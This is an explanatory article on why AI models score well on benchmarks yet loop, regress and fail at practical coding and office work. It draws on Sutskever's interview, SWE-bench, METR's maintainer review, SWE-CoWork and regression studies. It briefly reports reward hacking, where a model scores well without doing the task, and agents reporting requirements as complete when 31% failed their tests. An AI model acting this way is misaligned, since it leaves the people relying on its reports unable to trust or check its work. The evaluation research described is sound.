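# Why AI models that excel on tests still go in circles and fail at practical work

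## What Ilya Sutskever claimed in November 2025

By late 2025 the strongest large language models, which are programs that learn to write prose and code from very large amounts of text, matched human experts on difficult written exams but still made elementary mistakes in everyday work. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher and former chief scientist of OpenAI, described one of those mistakes in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that came out on 25 November. A user is "vibe coding", which means telling a model in ordinary language what a program should do and letting it write the code. The user asks the model to fix a bug. The model agrees that there is a bug, but its fix introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises "and brings back the first bug", and the user can go on alternating between the two. Sutskever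 asked how that was possible and said, "I'm not sure, but it does suggest that something strange is going on."

Sutskever had a large part in developing the methods he was questioning. He co-authored AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the present wave of machine learning in 2012, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence, a research company. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026), the company aims to build a single product, a safe AI system that surpasses human abilities.

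### Three claims in one answer

Sutskever told the story of the two bugs in reply to Patel's remark that the models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. He agreed that this was very confusing. Models did well on evals that he considered hard, he said, but their economic impact "seems to be dramatically behind", and a model that can do amazing things may also "repeat itself twice in some situation". An eval, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. For example, an eval could consist of a few hundred old programming-contest problems and a program that runs every solution and counts the correct ones.

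That answer combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI has changed the economy less than its test scores would suggest. This depends on firms, customers and laws as well as on models, so it could be true even if the models had no strange faults. Sutskever gave no figure for the effect or for how large it should have been. He also did not expect the lag to last, since he had predicted a moment earlier that strong economic forces would spread AI through the economy.

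Sutskever also claimed that models repeat themselves and bring back old bugs. Anyone with a log of a model's work can count how often this happens, but the two problems need separate counts because a model may be prone to one and rarely show the other. Bringing back a bug that an earlier change had removed is a regression, a change that breaks something that worked before. Taking the same step again with the same inputs and getting the same result is a loop.

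Both faults matter more now that companies are turning models into agents. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading the results until it declares the task done. To repair a program, for example, an agent opens the files, edits one, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and edits again. In Sutskever's story a person reports each bug, but an agent working alone has nobody to do that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, describes the failures of agents as riskier because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

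Sutskever thought the trouble came from the way companies train their models. To check this, a researcher would have to compare models that differ in little besides their training, which people outside the companies can seldom do. The *International AI Safety Report* offers a different explanation. It calls the abilities of current models "jagged" because the models do well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, and it attributes the "evaluation gap" between test results and practical usefulness to tests that leave out much of the complexity of real work. Both explanations could be true, but if the tests account for the whole gap, no hidden defect in the models is needed to explain it.

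### How companies train a model

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text piece by piece. After enough cookery books, it will predict "oven" after "preheat the". To predict well across so much text, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal about how people think. Sutskever described this data as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". He also saw a practical advantage in not having to think hard about which data to use, since pre-training uses all of it.

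Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If a model tries the same equation a hundred times, training makes attempts like the ones that reached the right answer more likely in future. Sutskever explained that in the basic procedure for longer tasks, the model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of actions before it produces a solution. The score for that solution is then the training signal for every action along the way, so the model learns nothing until it has produced a solution.

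To train a model on long tasks, developers use RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a grader. One environment might be a copy of an online shop, where an agent has to order a blue shirt in a certain size and a program checks the order. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025), a talk about the work of the company Prime Intellect, describes an environment as a package of tasks, rewards and a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and decides what history it sees. Developers can use the same package to train a model or to evaluate one. A benchmark and a training environment are therefore much the same kind of object, and a developer who has built one needs little extra effort to build the other. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, call environments central to how the leading companies train their models.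 They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

The training distribution is the range and mix of situations a model was trained on. For a coding model, it might consist mostly of small web programs and include nothing like a bank's forty-year-old payroll system. Generalization means doing well in situations that differ from those in training. The coding model generalizes if it can also repair the payroll system.

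### Two explanations

Sutskever first gave what he called the more whimsical explanation, that RL may make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". He thought it may leave them too unaware to do basic things, even while it makes them more aware in other ways. He did not give a mechanism, but one possible mechanism follows from his description of RL. The score depends on what the grader checks, so attention to anything else does not raise it. After long training of this kind, a model might address the current complaint without preserving its previous fix. This would fit the story of the two bugs, but so would several other explanations, including that the model misunderstood how the two parts of the program interact.

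He spent more time on the choice of training tasks. Pre-training takes in everything, but in RL somebody has to choose which environments to build from an enormous range of possibilities. From what he had heard, all the companies have teams that produce new environments and add them to the training mix. He said these teams want the model's evals to look great at release, so they ask what kind of RL would help. He thought people do this "inadvertently". He was describing how evals influence which environments teams build, and did not accuse anyone of training on the test questions themselves. Patel jokingly suggested that the real reward hacking comes from human researchers who care too much about evals. Reward hacking usually means that a model gets a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended.

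Sutskever said that training on tasks modelled on benchmarks, combined with models' inadequate generalization, "has the potential to explain a lot of what we are seeing". If skill carried over well to other work, such training would do little damage, because a model that had become superb at contest problems would also be good at looking after a company's code. He compared models to a student who practises for programming contests a hundred times longer than a gifted classmate and does worse in a later career. Later in the interview he called weak generalization the most fundamental thing about the models. He placed less importance on a better value function, which is a learned estimate, available midway through a task, of how well things are going.

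Sutskever was more confident in some of these claims than in others. He offered "possible explanations" that "could" account for much of the puzzle, relied on hearsay for what the companies' teams do, and said that nobody yet understands what the disconnect between eval performance and real-world performance means. But he called it "super obvious" that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He gave no data for any of these claims. When he set out the puzzle, he named no model, benchmark or failure rate and described no experiment. He also said that a model's mistake could come from pre-training data that happens to give poor support on that point, rather than from RL, and that it is very hard to find out whether that is the cause.

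Sutskever also has a stake in the answer. He told Patel that his company would have "something worthy" if its ideas about understanding generalization turned out to be correct, but he declined to describe them. According to Singh, investors have put a reported $8 billion into the company, Safe Superintelligence. This is a reason to look for measurements by people who do not depend on the outcome, though it does not make him wrong.

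He also told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Three days after the interview came out, he clarified on the social network X that scaling up current technology would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, although something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The leading models when he spoke included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and companies have since replaced them with stronger ones. He expected models to improve, so their higher scores in 2026 do not refute him. Testing his claims requires evidence about the particular failures he described and the causes he proposed for them.

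### What each explanation predicts

If training environments modelled on benchmarks are the main cause, the gap between test scores and practical results should be widest on work that least resembles a benchmark, such as a long job with vague instructions or code that other people will have to maintain for years. The gap should also close as companies broaden their environments to cover such work. Patel described this approach in the interview. If superhuman results in coding contests do not give a model better judgement about a codebase, companies could add environments in which it has to build good applications of many kinds.

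If weak generalization is the deeper cause, the gap should persist however many environments the companies add, because each one would improve the model on the work it simulates and do little for anything else. Failures would shift to other tasks without becoming rare. Patel asked whether developers should instead stop adding environments and look for an approach that lets a model learn in one and get better at something different.

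A gap that is widest on unfamiliar work is consistent with both of these explanations and with the view that tests leave too much out, so that finding alone cannot show which is right. A better test is whether models improve at a kind of work for which nobody has built environments while companies broaden their training elsewhere. If they do, skills are carrying over and Sutskever was too pessimistic about generalization, but if they improve only at the targeted work, he was right about it. Outsiders seldom know which environments a company has used, so this test is hard to run on the strongest models and easier on small ones that researchers train themselves.

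If RL makes models single-minded, their failures should depend on the amount of RL, not its subject matter. The same model should repeat itself more and neglect its surroundings more after RL than before it, even on tasks close to the benchmarks, and broader environments alone would not fix this. Near the end of the interview, Sutskever said he believed that models from different companies resemble each other because they are pre-trained on the same data, and that differences begin to appear with RL. If RL causes the failures, their frequency should therefore vary between companies' models. Equal rates would make pre-training a more likely cause, or the teams' shared habit of taking inspiration from the same public benchmarks.

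Economic statistics reflect both the quality of the models and how quickly businesses change, so they can't settle any of these questions about training. They are still relevant to the claim that started the conversation. If models stop bringing back old bugs and their economic effect still lags behind their test scores, the lag must have causes that no change in training will remove.

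## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

The best-known eval for programming is SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, which *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) calls the de facto standard for coding agents. Its tasks come from real software projects, so a high score is some evidence that a model can do a programmer's work. The strength of that evidence depends on how the benchmark's makers build each task and what the grader checks.

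### One task from start to finish

A repository is a project's source code and the record of past changes to it. The repositories in SWE-bench belong to established open-source projects written in Python, such as scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and pytest, a tool for testing programs. Each task is based on a problem that someone had described in a written report, called an issue, and a programmer had then fixed. SWE-bench uses the code as it stood just before the fix.

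Suppose the issue is that a calendar library rejects 29 February 2028, which is a valid date. The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, which is what a maintainer would see, according to Epoch AI. It looks for the function that checks dates, edits a line or two and perhaps runs the program to see whether the problem is gone. It produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

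The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. Each test is a small program that uses one part of the software and checks the answer. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human programmer's repair. One might check that the library accepts 29 February 2028. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the repair, and they catch regressions, for example by checking that the library still rejects 31 April.

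The task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes. A patch that fixes the leap year but breaks one other date gets zero, the same as an empty patch. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. Le and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 human-checked tasks, which means its patches passed all the tests on about 364 of them.

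SWE-bench's rule is strict about regressions, the kind of failure in Sutskever's story of the two bugs. But the grader runs the tests once, on the finished code, after a single request. In the story, the old bug came back after the user made a second complaint. A SWE-bench task has no second request, so a model could have this fault without losing points.

### What the format leaves out

In most programming jobs, somebody has to find out who wants the change, how it should behave in unusual cases and which of two documents is out of date. In SWE-bench, that work is largely done before the agent starts. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which describes a harder successor to SWE-bench, notes that benchmark makers often remove ambiguous or underspecified issues. This is reasonable, because no fixed set of tests can fairly grade an answer to an ambiguous question, but it means the score excludes the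 cases in which a programmer would have had to ask.

Instructions also change during the work. *SWE-Together* (2026) includes these changes by building its tasks from recordings of real coding sessions. A program plays the original user and steps in when conditions taken from the recording arise. The benchmark measures how much correction the agent needed as well as whether the final code works. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) gives its simulated users different personalities. In a preliminary run on 11 tasks, agents caused more regressions when the requirements changed or had few constraints. That is too few tasks to establish a rate, but the direction of the result fits Sutskever's story.

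Hidden tests also miss much of what programmers mean by quality. A repair that copies the same twenty lines into three files passes as easily as a tidy one, but whoever changes those lines a year later has to change them in all three places. Le and colleagues cite work estimating that up to 80% of software effort goes into maintaining and extending old code. A SWE-bench agent never has to work with its own patch again.

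### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked how closely the automated verdict matches a human one in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They saw each patch as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge or send back, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

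Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated that figure as the highest rate to expect and divided the models' results by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke code elsewhere. Still others did not properly fix the reported problem even though they passed every test, so the tests for those issues were not thorough enough. The style complaints are easier to discount, because a reviewer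 could ask for a tidier version.

That possibility is the main limit of the study. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. METR found that acceptance by maintainers had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when it counted only models that had been the best at their release. The study is therefore good evidence that the two measures differ, but it provides only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing.

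### Tests that put more of the work back

In December 2025, Le and colleagues introduced SWE-EVO, a benchmark of 48 larger tasks from seven Python projects. In each task, the agent receives the release notes for a new version of the software and has to turn the previous version into the new one. The human programmers originally changed an average of 610 lines in 21 files per task, compared with an average of about 17 lines per human patch in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified.

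GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified but resolved 11 of these 48 tasks, or 22.9%. The 72.8% comes from SWE-bench's own website and was measured with a different harness, which may explain part of the drop. The harness clearly mattered for some models. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, resolved 19 of the 48 tasks (39.6%) with the SWE-agent harness and only 2 with the OpenHands harness. That 39.6% is the highest score in the results, although the study's summary names GPT-5.4 as the best model, with 25%.

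In SWE-EVO, the agent still starts with a written account of what to build. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026, removes most of that account. It consists of 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom has certain responsibilities and knows only some of the facts. The agent starts with a note of a little over 200 words, and six colleagues on average hold the important requirements, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German news site. The agent has to question them, read documents and old chats, and resolve contradictions before it can write the right code.

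Xuan tested eleven models. The two best passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. KIberblick reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7.

To check whether agents fail because they never find out what they are supposed to build, Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments than before. As a rough calculation, if every assignment had six requirements and an agent met each one independently, raising its chance of meeting each requirement from 63% to 79% would raise the share of assignments it completed from about 6% (0.63⁶) to about 24%. The real number did not rise, so the failures cannot have been independent in this way. Perhaps most assignments contain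 at least one requirement that the agents miss even when they have it in writing.

The records of the agents' work show that Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents did not follow up. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests, and people relying on such a report in a real company would not know which ones to check.

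Tests of office work have produced similar results. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four scenarios, and each model attempts each task once. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the tasks as projects of several weeks that draw on thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, or about three of them. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources, and a manager could hardly notice these omissions without repeating the research.

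GDPx extends the idea to eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released it on 2 November 2026. It has 206 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) that each task has a time limit of eight hours and that the models ran in their makers' own harnesses where possible. In the finance example that Under30CEO describes, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files.

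Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields use a pass-or-fail grade and others a scale, that the score averages three attempts and that all fields count equally. The 12% is therefore not the share of tasks that Opus 5.5 finished. Because it scored zero in law and finance, Opus 5.5 must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine fields.

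Tamindir adds that the tasks came from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies. These startups probably know where current models fail, which helps them write hard tasks. They also profit when AI companies want more data for work on which models score badly, so an outside check of the tasks would be useful.

### How the scoring rule moves the number

Some of these low figures count only complete successes. That rule makes sense for a payment system, where one wrong step can make the rest useless. For a draft report that an editor will revise anyway, partial credit better reflects how much work the model has saved. The choice of rule can change a score by tens of points even when the model's work is the same.

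Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* has 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints and also tracks how bloated the code becomes. It lists three success rates for each run, called "core", "iso" and "strict". GPT-6 Astra solved 136 checkpoints under the core rule, 62 under iso and 32 under strict. The data company Snowflake ran every task in *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents* three times and reported both the average success rate and the share of tasks that an agent solved all three times. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports the average score on a benchmark that the payments company Stripe published in November 2026, along with the share of runs that passed every required check.

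| Benchmark | Model | More lenient rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCode Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% of checkpoints ("core") | 16.3% of checkpoints ("strict") |
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | about 63% of fail-to-pass tests | 8 of 101 assignments |
| Snowflake's data-eng-bench | Claude Opus 5 | 73.8% on an average attempt | 64.1% on all three attempts |
| Stripe Evals | several coding agents | average score of 78.1% | 29.4% of runs pass every required check |

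The scoring rule can also change which model scores higher. On SlopCode Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra under the core rule (70.9% against 69.4%) but slightly lower under the strict rule (14.3% against 16.3%).

Le and colleagues tried to give partial credit without excusing regressions. Their "fix rate" for one task is:

- the number of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, divided by the number of all fail-to-pass tests, if every pass-to-pass test still passes;
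- zero, if any pass-to-pass test fails.

An agent that repairs 60 of 80 faults and breaks nothing has a fix rate of 75%, but one that repairs 79 and breaks one old feature scores zero. With the OpenHands harness, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b each resolved one of the 48 tasks. GPT-4.1 had a fix rate of 4.65% and gpt-oss-120b had 2.08%, so GPT-4.1 made a little progress that the count of resolved tasks didn't show.

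Artificial Analysis has since switched to scoring AA-Briefcase with Elo, a system from chess that turns direct comparisons into a rating. Elo is useful for finding out which of two models produced the better report, but a model can have the highest rating and still finish almost none of the projects.

SWE-bench and SWE-EVO's main score both use an all-or-nothing rule, so a difference in rules cannot explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse on SWE-EVO. But the rule is much harsher on a large task, because one failure among hundreds of tests means the model gets no credit for the task.

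### Faults in the tests themselves

Published benchmarks can leak into training data. The issues and fixes in SWE-bench were on public websites, and models are pre-trained on large amounts of public text and code. Scale Labs thinks models have probably already seen the code that such benchmarks test them on. A model that remembers a fix can pass without working out the problem, and its score then overstates its ability. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that models have come close to 100% on SWE-bench and its variants, "possibly" because the problems got into their training data. Stronger models would also get higher scores, so the scores alone don't show that this happened.

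Broken tests can make a score too low by rejecting good patches. For example, a hidden test might require a particular error message that the issue never mentioned. Epoch AI once estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. It thought the rate was this low partly because the projects' maintainers had merged the original repairs. Merging shows that the original repair was good, but the tests might still reject a different good repair, so the true rate could be higher. METR asked maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found that the grader had rejected valid patches for 1 of the 27 issues.

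These two faults can hide each other. The tests and the original repair came from the same project, so a model that has memorized the repair will pass even a test that unfairly rejects every other correct solution. If 5% of the tasks had such tests, a model that solved every problem in its own way would score 95%, and a score of 99% would be a reason to suspect a leak.

To make leaks less likely, Scale's researchers took SWE-bench Pro's open-source tasks from projects with strict copyleft licences, which they expected to keep the code out of companies' training data. When *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in September 2025, the best model was GPT-5, with 23.3%. The leading models' scores have since moved close together, and when models are only a few points apart, a handful of leaked or broken tasks can decide their order. According to VentureBeat's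 *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the same models' scores were far apart on a newer benchmark with 113 tasks, where GPT-5.5 came first with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model.

A company's safety measures can also lower a score. SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on GDPx, according to Tamindir. When SemiAnalysis leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters were active, GPT-6 Astra moves into first place. In those three fields the benchmark measures what the companies allow as well as what the models can do. Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis also ran its quality checks on another popular coding benchmark and classed nearly half of the tasks as broken. SemiAnalysis was promoting a rival product, so that figure needs independent confirmation.

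### Why a low score does not reveal its cause

Models score lower on SWE-EVO, SWE-CoWork, AA-Briefcase and GDPx than on SWE-bench, as we would expect if companies model their training tasks on benchmarks. But these tests are also harder, and people would do worse on them too.

Simple arithmetic could account for most of the fall on SWE-EVO. If a release is a bundle of SWE-bench issues and the agent has a 72.8% chance of getting each one right, it would resolve every issue in about 28% of the bundles of four and about 20% of the bundles of five. GPT-5.2's score of 22.9% is between the two. Real releases vary more, and the calculation assumes that the issues are independent, but it explains a large fall without reference to how OpenAI trained the model. Larger tasks were also harder in the benchmark's results. The tasks that no model resolved combined almost 15 pull requests on average, and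 the easiest ones fewer than two. Unfamiliar projects are unlikely to explain the fall, because SWE-EVO takes its repositories from SWE-bench and a related collection.

Benchmark makers can also produce low scores by choosing hard cases. *VibeSWEBench* consists of tasks from real sessions in which people and coding agents had failed together. Its best result was 20.87%, for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, with 36.11% on repairing bugs and 2.56% on building new software from scratch. The failures are worth studying, but low scores are to be expected on tasks taken from past failures, and the scores do not show what caused them.

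Tests on private code help show whether models do well only on problems they have already seen. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks based on changes that the company's engineers had already merged. Nearly all come from a private codebase, mostly in Java and C++, with 63,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for each project in SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. Counting the best of three attempts raises every model's score, and Snowflake was also testing its own coding agent on the same tasks. Even so, a model that could only remember public fixes would not have come close to solving 62.

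Snowflake's tasks have the same form as SWE-bench's, with a description of what to build and hidden tests that decide the result. Models may therefore score high because clearly described tasks are easier, because companies have trained them on thousands of tasks in this form, or both.

To separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of training, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on models, such as human performance. If experienced engineers resolved 90% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and 30% of a set of SWE-EVO tasks in the same amount of time, a similar drop in a model's score would be weak evidence about its training. METR's 68% baseline served this purpose on a small scale. Without it, the gap between maintainers and the automated grader would have been 34.9 points instead of 24.2.

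SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. Deng and colleagues published the problems from 11 of them, but not those from 12 others or from 18 that belong to private companies. A model that does much better on the public problems may have learned from them, though company code could also be harder. The clearest sign that models had learned from the public problems would be a gap that is small for models from before September 2025 and large for later ones.

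That comparison would expose models that had learned the published problems. Sutskever's claim is about training tasks that resemble a benchmark, and such training could raise scores on the secret problems just as much. To detect this effect, a researcher would need two sets of tasks that are new to the model and equally hard for people, with only one set in the usual benchmark form. For example, an engineer might need two hours to repair a well-described fault, and also two hours to learn from three colleagues what a vague complaint means and resolve it. If engineers did equally well at both, but a model repaired most of the faults and resolved few of the complaints, difficulty could not explain the gap.

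Pre-training could still be the cause of the gap, because public code contains many documented repairs and few records of conversations between colleagues. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same comparison on the model as it was before reinforcement learning, or train copies of one model in different environments and see whether the gap changes.

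## Why coding agents undo their own fixes and repeat failed steps

SWE-bench grades only the finished patch, so counting regressions and loops requires following a model through many rounds of work, as four 2026 studies did. Their results suggest that the two behaviours have different causes. Models often break working code by making changes that conflict with it, even when the earlier requests are still in their context. They repeat steps far more often when the harness has dropped the record of what they did.

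### Repairing a program that may not be broken

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had a model look for a bug in a program and return a changed version, which then became its next input. They ran this process on 800 C++ programs, typically about 40 lines long, that people had submitted to programming contests. Some were correct and some were not. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every hidden test for its problem.

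The model had no access to those tests, their results or any earlier version of the program. It was told only that the program might contain bugs. A coding agent normally has more information, but the researchers point out that similar conditions arise when a user approves every change without checking, when the history exceeds the model's input limit, or when one agent hands code to another.

The researchers treat the process as a dynamical system, a rule that turns the current state into the next one. The state here is the text of the program. In the main runs, the model always chose the most likely next piece of text, so the same program always produced the same reply. A run could then settle on a program that the model left unchanged, or it could return to an earlier version and repeat the same cycle of changes forever.

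The repair rate is the probability that an incorrect program becomes correct in the next round, and the damage rate is the probability that a correct program becomes incorrect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, made small edits in runs that began with correct programs, its repair rate was 0.062 and its damage rate was 0.293.

Imagine 100 correct programs and apply those rates. After one round about 71 are still correct. In the second round the model breaks about 21 of the 71 and repairs about 2 of the 29 that it had broken, which leaves 52. The number keeps falling until the model repairs as many programs in each round as it breaks. If *p* is the share of correct programs, that happens when

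*p* × 0.293 = (1 − *p*) × 0.062,

so *p* = 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293), or about 17%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters for this result. A model that edited a tenth as often, with the same ratio, would end up at the same 17% but take about ten times as long to get there.

This two-state sketch is rough because it assumes that every correct program is equally easy to break and every incorrect one equally easy to repair. In the measurements for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rates depended on how a run began, which would not happen if that assumption were true. The last column applies the same formula to each pair of rates.

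| Type of edit | Program at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Long-run correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| Small edits | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Rewriting the whole program | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Rewriting the whole program | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |

With small edits, the model repaired correct programs that it had broken more often than programs that had started out wrong. One likely reason is that a program it had just broken was a single edit away from working, whereas a contestant's wrong answer might rest on a wrong idea. That reason does not fit the whole-program rewrites, where the repair rate was higher for programs that had started out wrong. The sketch also ignores that a program never changes again once the model reports no bug. Instead, the formula applies the same risk of breaking to every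 correct program in every round.

The last row of the table is an exception to the study's general finding that damage is at least as common as repair, because rewriting an entire wrong program helped more often than it hurt. Small edits did the most harm. The other model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, was worse at them, with a damage rate of 0.424 and a repair rate of 0.041 in runs that began with correct programs.

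A model with a high damage rate is not necessarily bad at repairs. Most changes would break a working program and few would fix a broken one, so even a good programmer who had to keep changing a correct program would eventually break it. The mistake is editing a correct program at all, and both models regularly reported bugs in programs that had none.

### How a fix comes and goes

Some runs ended in cycles. In one example from Wang-Lin and colleagues, a program had to calculate the length of a domain name from the positions of its first and last letters. Letters 3 to 7 make five letters, so the usual formula is end minus start plus one. In one round, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite argued that the formula needed the "plus one" but then deleted it. In the next, it criticised the "plus one" but then restored it.

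Some cycles contained only correct programs, which wasted effort but did no harm. Others contained only incorrect programs, and a third group included both. The shortest cycles in the third group had two steps and alternated endlessly between a correct program and an incorrect one. They are the study's closest parallel to the two bugs in Sutskever's story.

Small edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-program rewrites. The small edits came with written reasoning, so the researchers tested whether the reasoning was responsible by asking for it before full rewrites too. They found that the type of edit made the difference. They suggest that a model rewriting everything can keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a model changing one place at a time has to compensate for each change with another. Suppose one part of a program counts the last letter and another part doesn't. Adding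 one at a step they share would resolve a complaint about one part but cause a complaint about the other. A lasting fix would make both parts count the same way, which takes more than one small edit.

The researchers could run Qwen2.5-7B on their own machine, so they could examine its internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They collected activations for programs that Qwen confidently judged to be buggy and for programs that it confidently judged to be clean. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction that they could add to the model's activations or subtract from them. When they subtracted it, the model stopped editing completely, so it preserved all the correct programs and repaired none of the incorrect ones. When they added a larger amount, the model wrote that a correct "Hello, World!" program "is correct and contains a bug".

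The researchers sorted the programs by the model's own verdict, so the direction tracks whether the model believes a program has a bug, not whether it does. Turning the direction down trades missed bugs for false alarms. To avoid both, a model needs outside evidence, such as test results. Wang-Lin and colleagues withheld test results, so their rates probably overstate the problem for an agent that runs a program's tests after each edit and stops when they pass.

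### When a new request breaks an earlier one

Users also ask for new features, and a model has to add them without losing the old ones. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, tested this with 542 short Python tasks and six models. Each conversation had eight requests, starting with one for a function, such as one that returns the largest number in a list. The next two were to reject invalid inputs and to accept numbers written as text. Later requests were for a cache (a store of past answers), further functions, a new code structure, logging and a faster method. Each new request included an instruction to preserve what the model had already built.

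The model could see the whole conversation, including its own earlier code. After every reply, the researchers ran the original tests for the first request, changing only how the tests called the code if its structure had changed. A drop in the pass rate therefore meant the model had broken something that used to work.

| Model | After request 1 | After request 3 | After request 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
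| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 80.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5% | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7% | 49.5% | 57.9% |
| DS-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5% | 24.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 49.5% | 31.6% |

Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks ended with a smaller share of tests passing than at the start. Of the tasks a model had solved perfectly at first, between 46% and 82% failed at least one original test by the end. For most models, the biggest losses came with the second or third request, so they did not require a long conversation.

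Four of the researchers examined 384 failures and assigned each one a cause. All four agreed on 277 of them. In 55.7% of the failures, new code conflicted with earlier requirements. In 21.1%, the model seemed to have forgotten or only partly remembered an earlier requirement. Another 10.7% came from code that had grown too complex or had lost a necessary part. The remaining 12.5% were mistakes in the first reply, which cannot be regressions.

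The most common conflict was a new check that rejected valid inputs. For example, a function that adds up a list of prices should return 0 for an empty list. If the user then asks for the function to reject invalid inputs, a model might add a check that treats an empty list as an error. The check seems to satisfy the latest request, and the original request is still in the model's context, but the model has not worked out that both requests affect the empty list.

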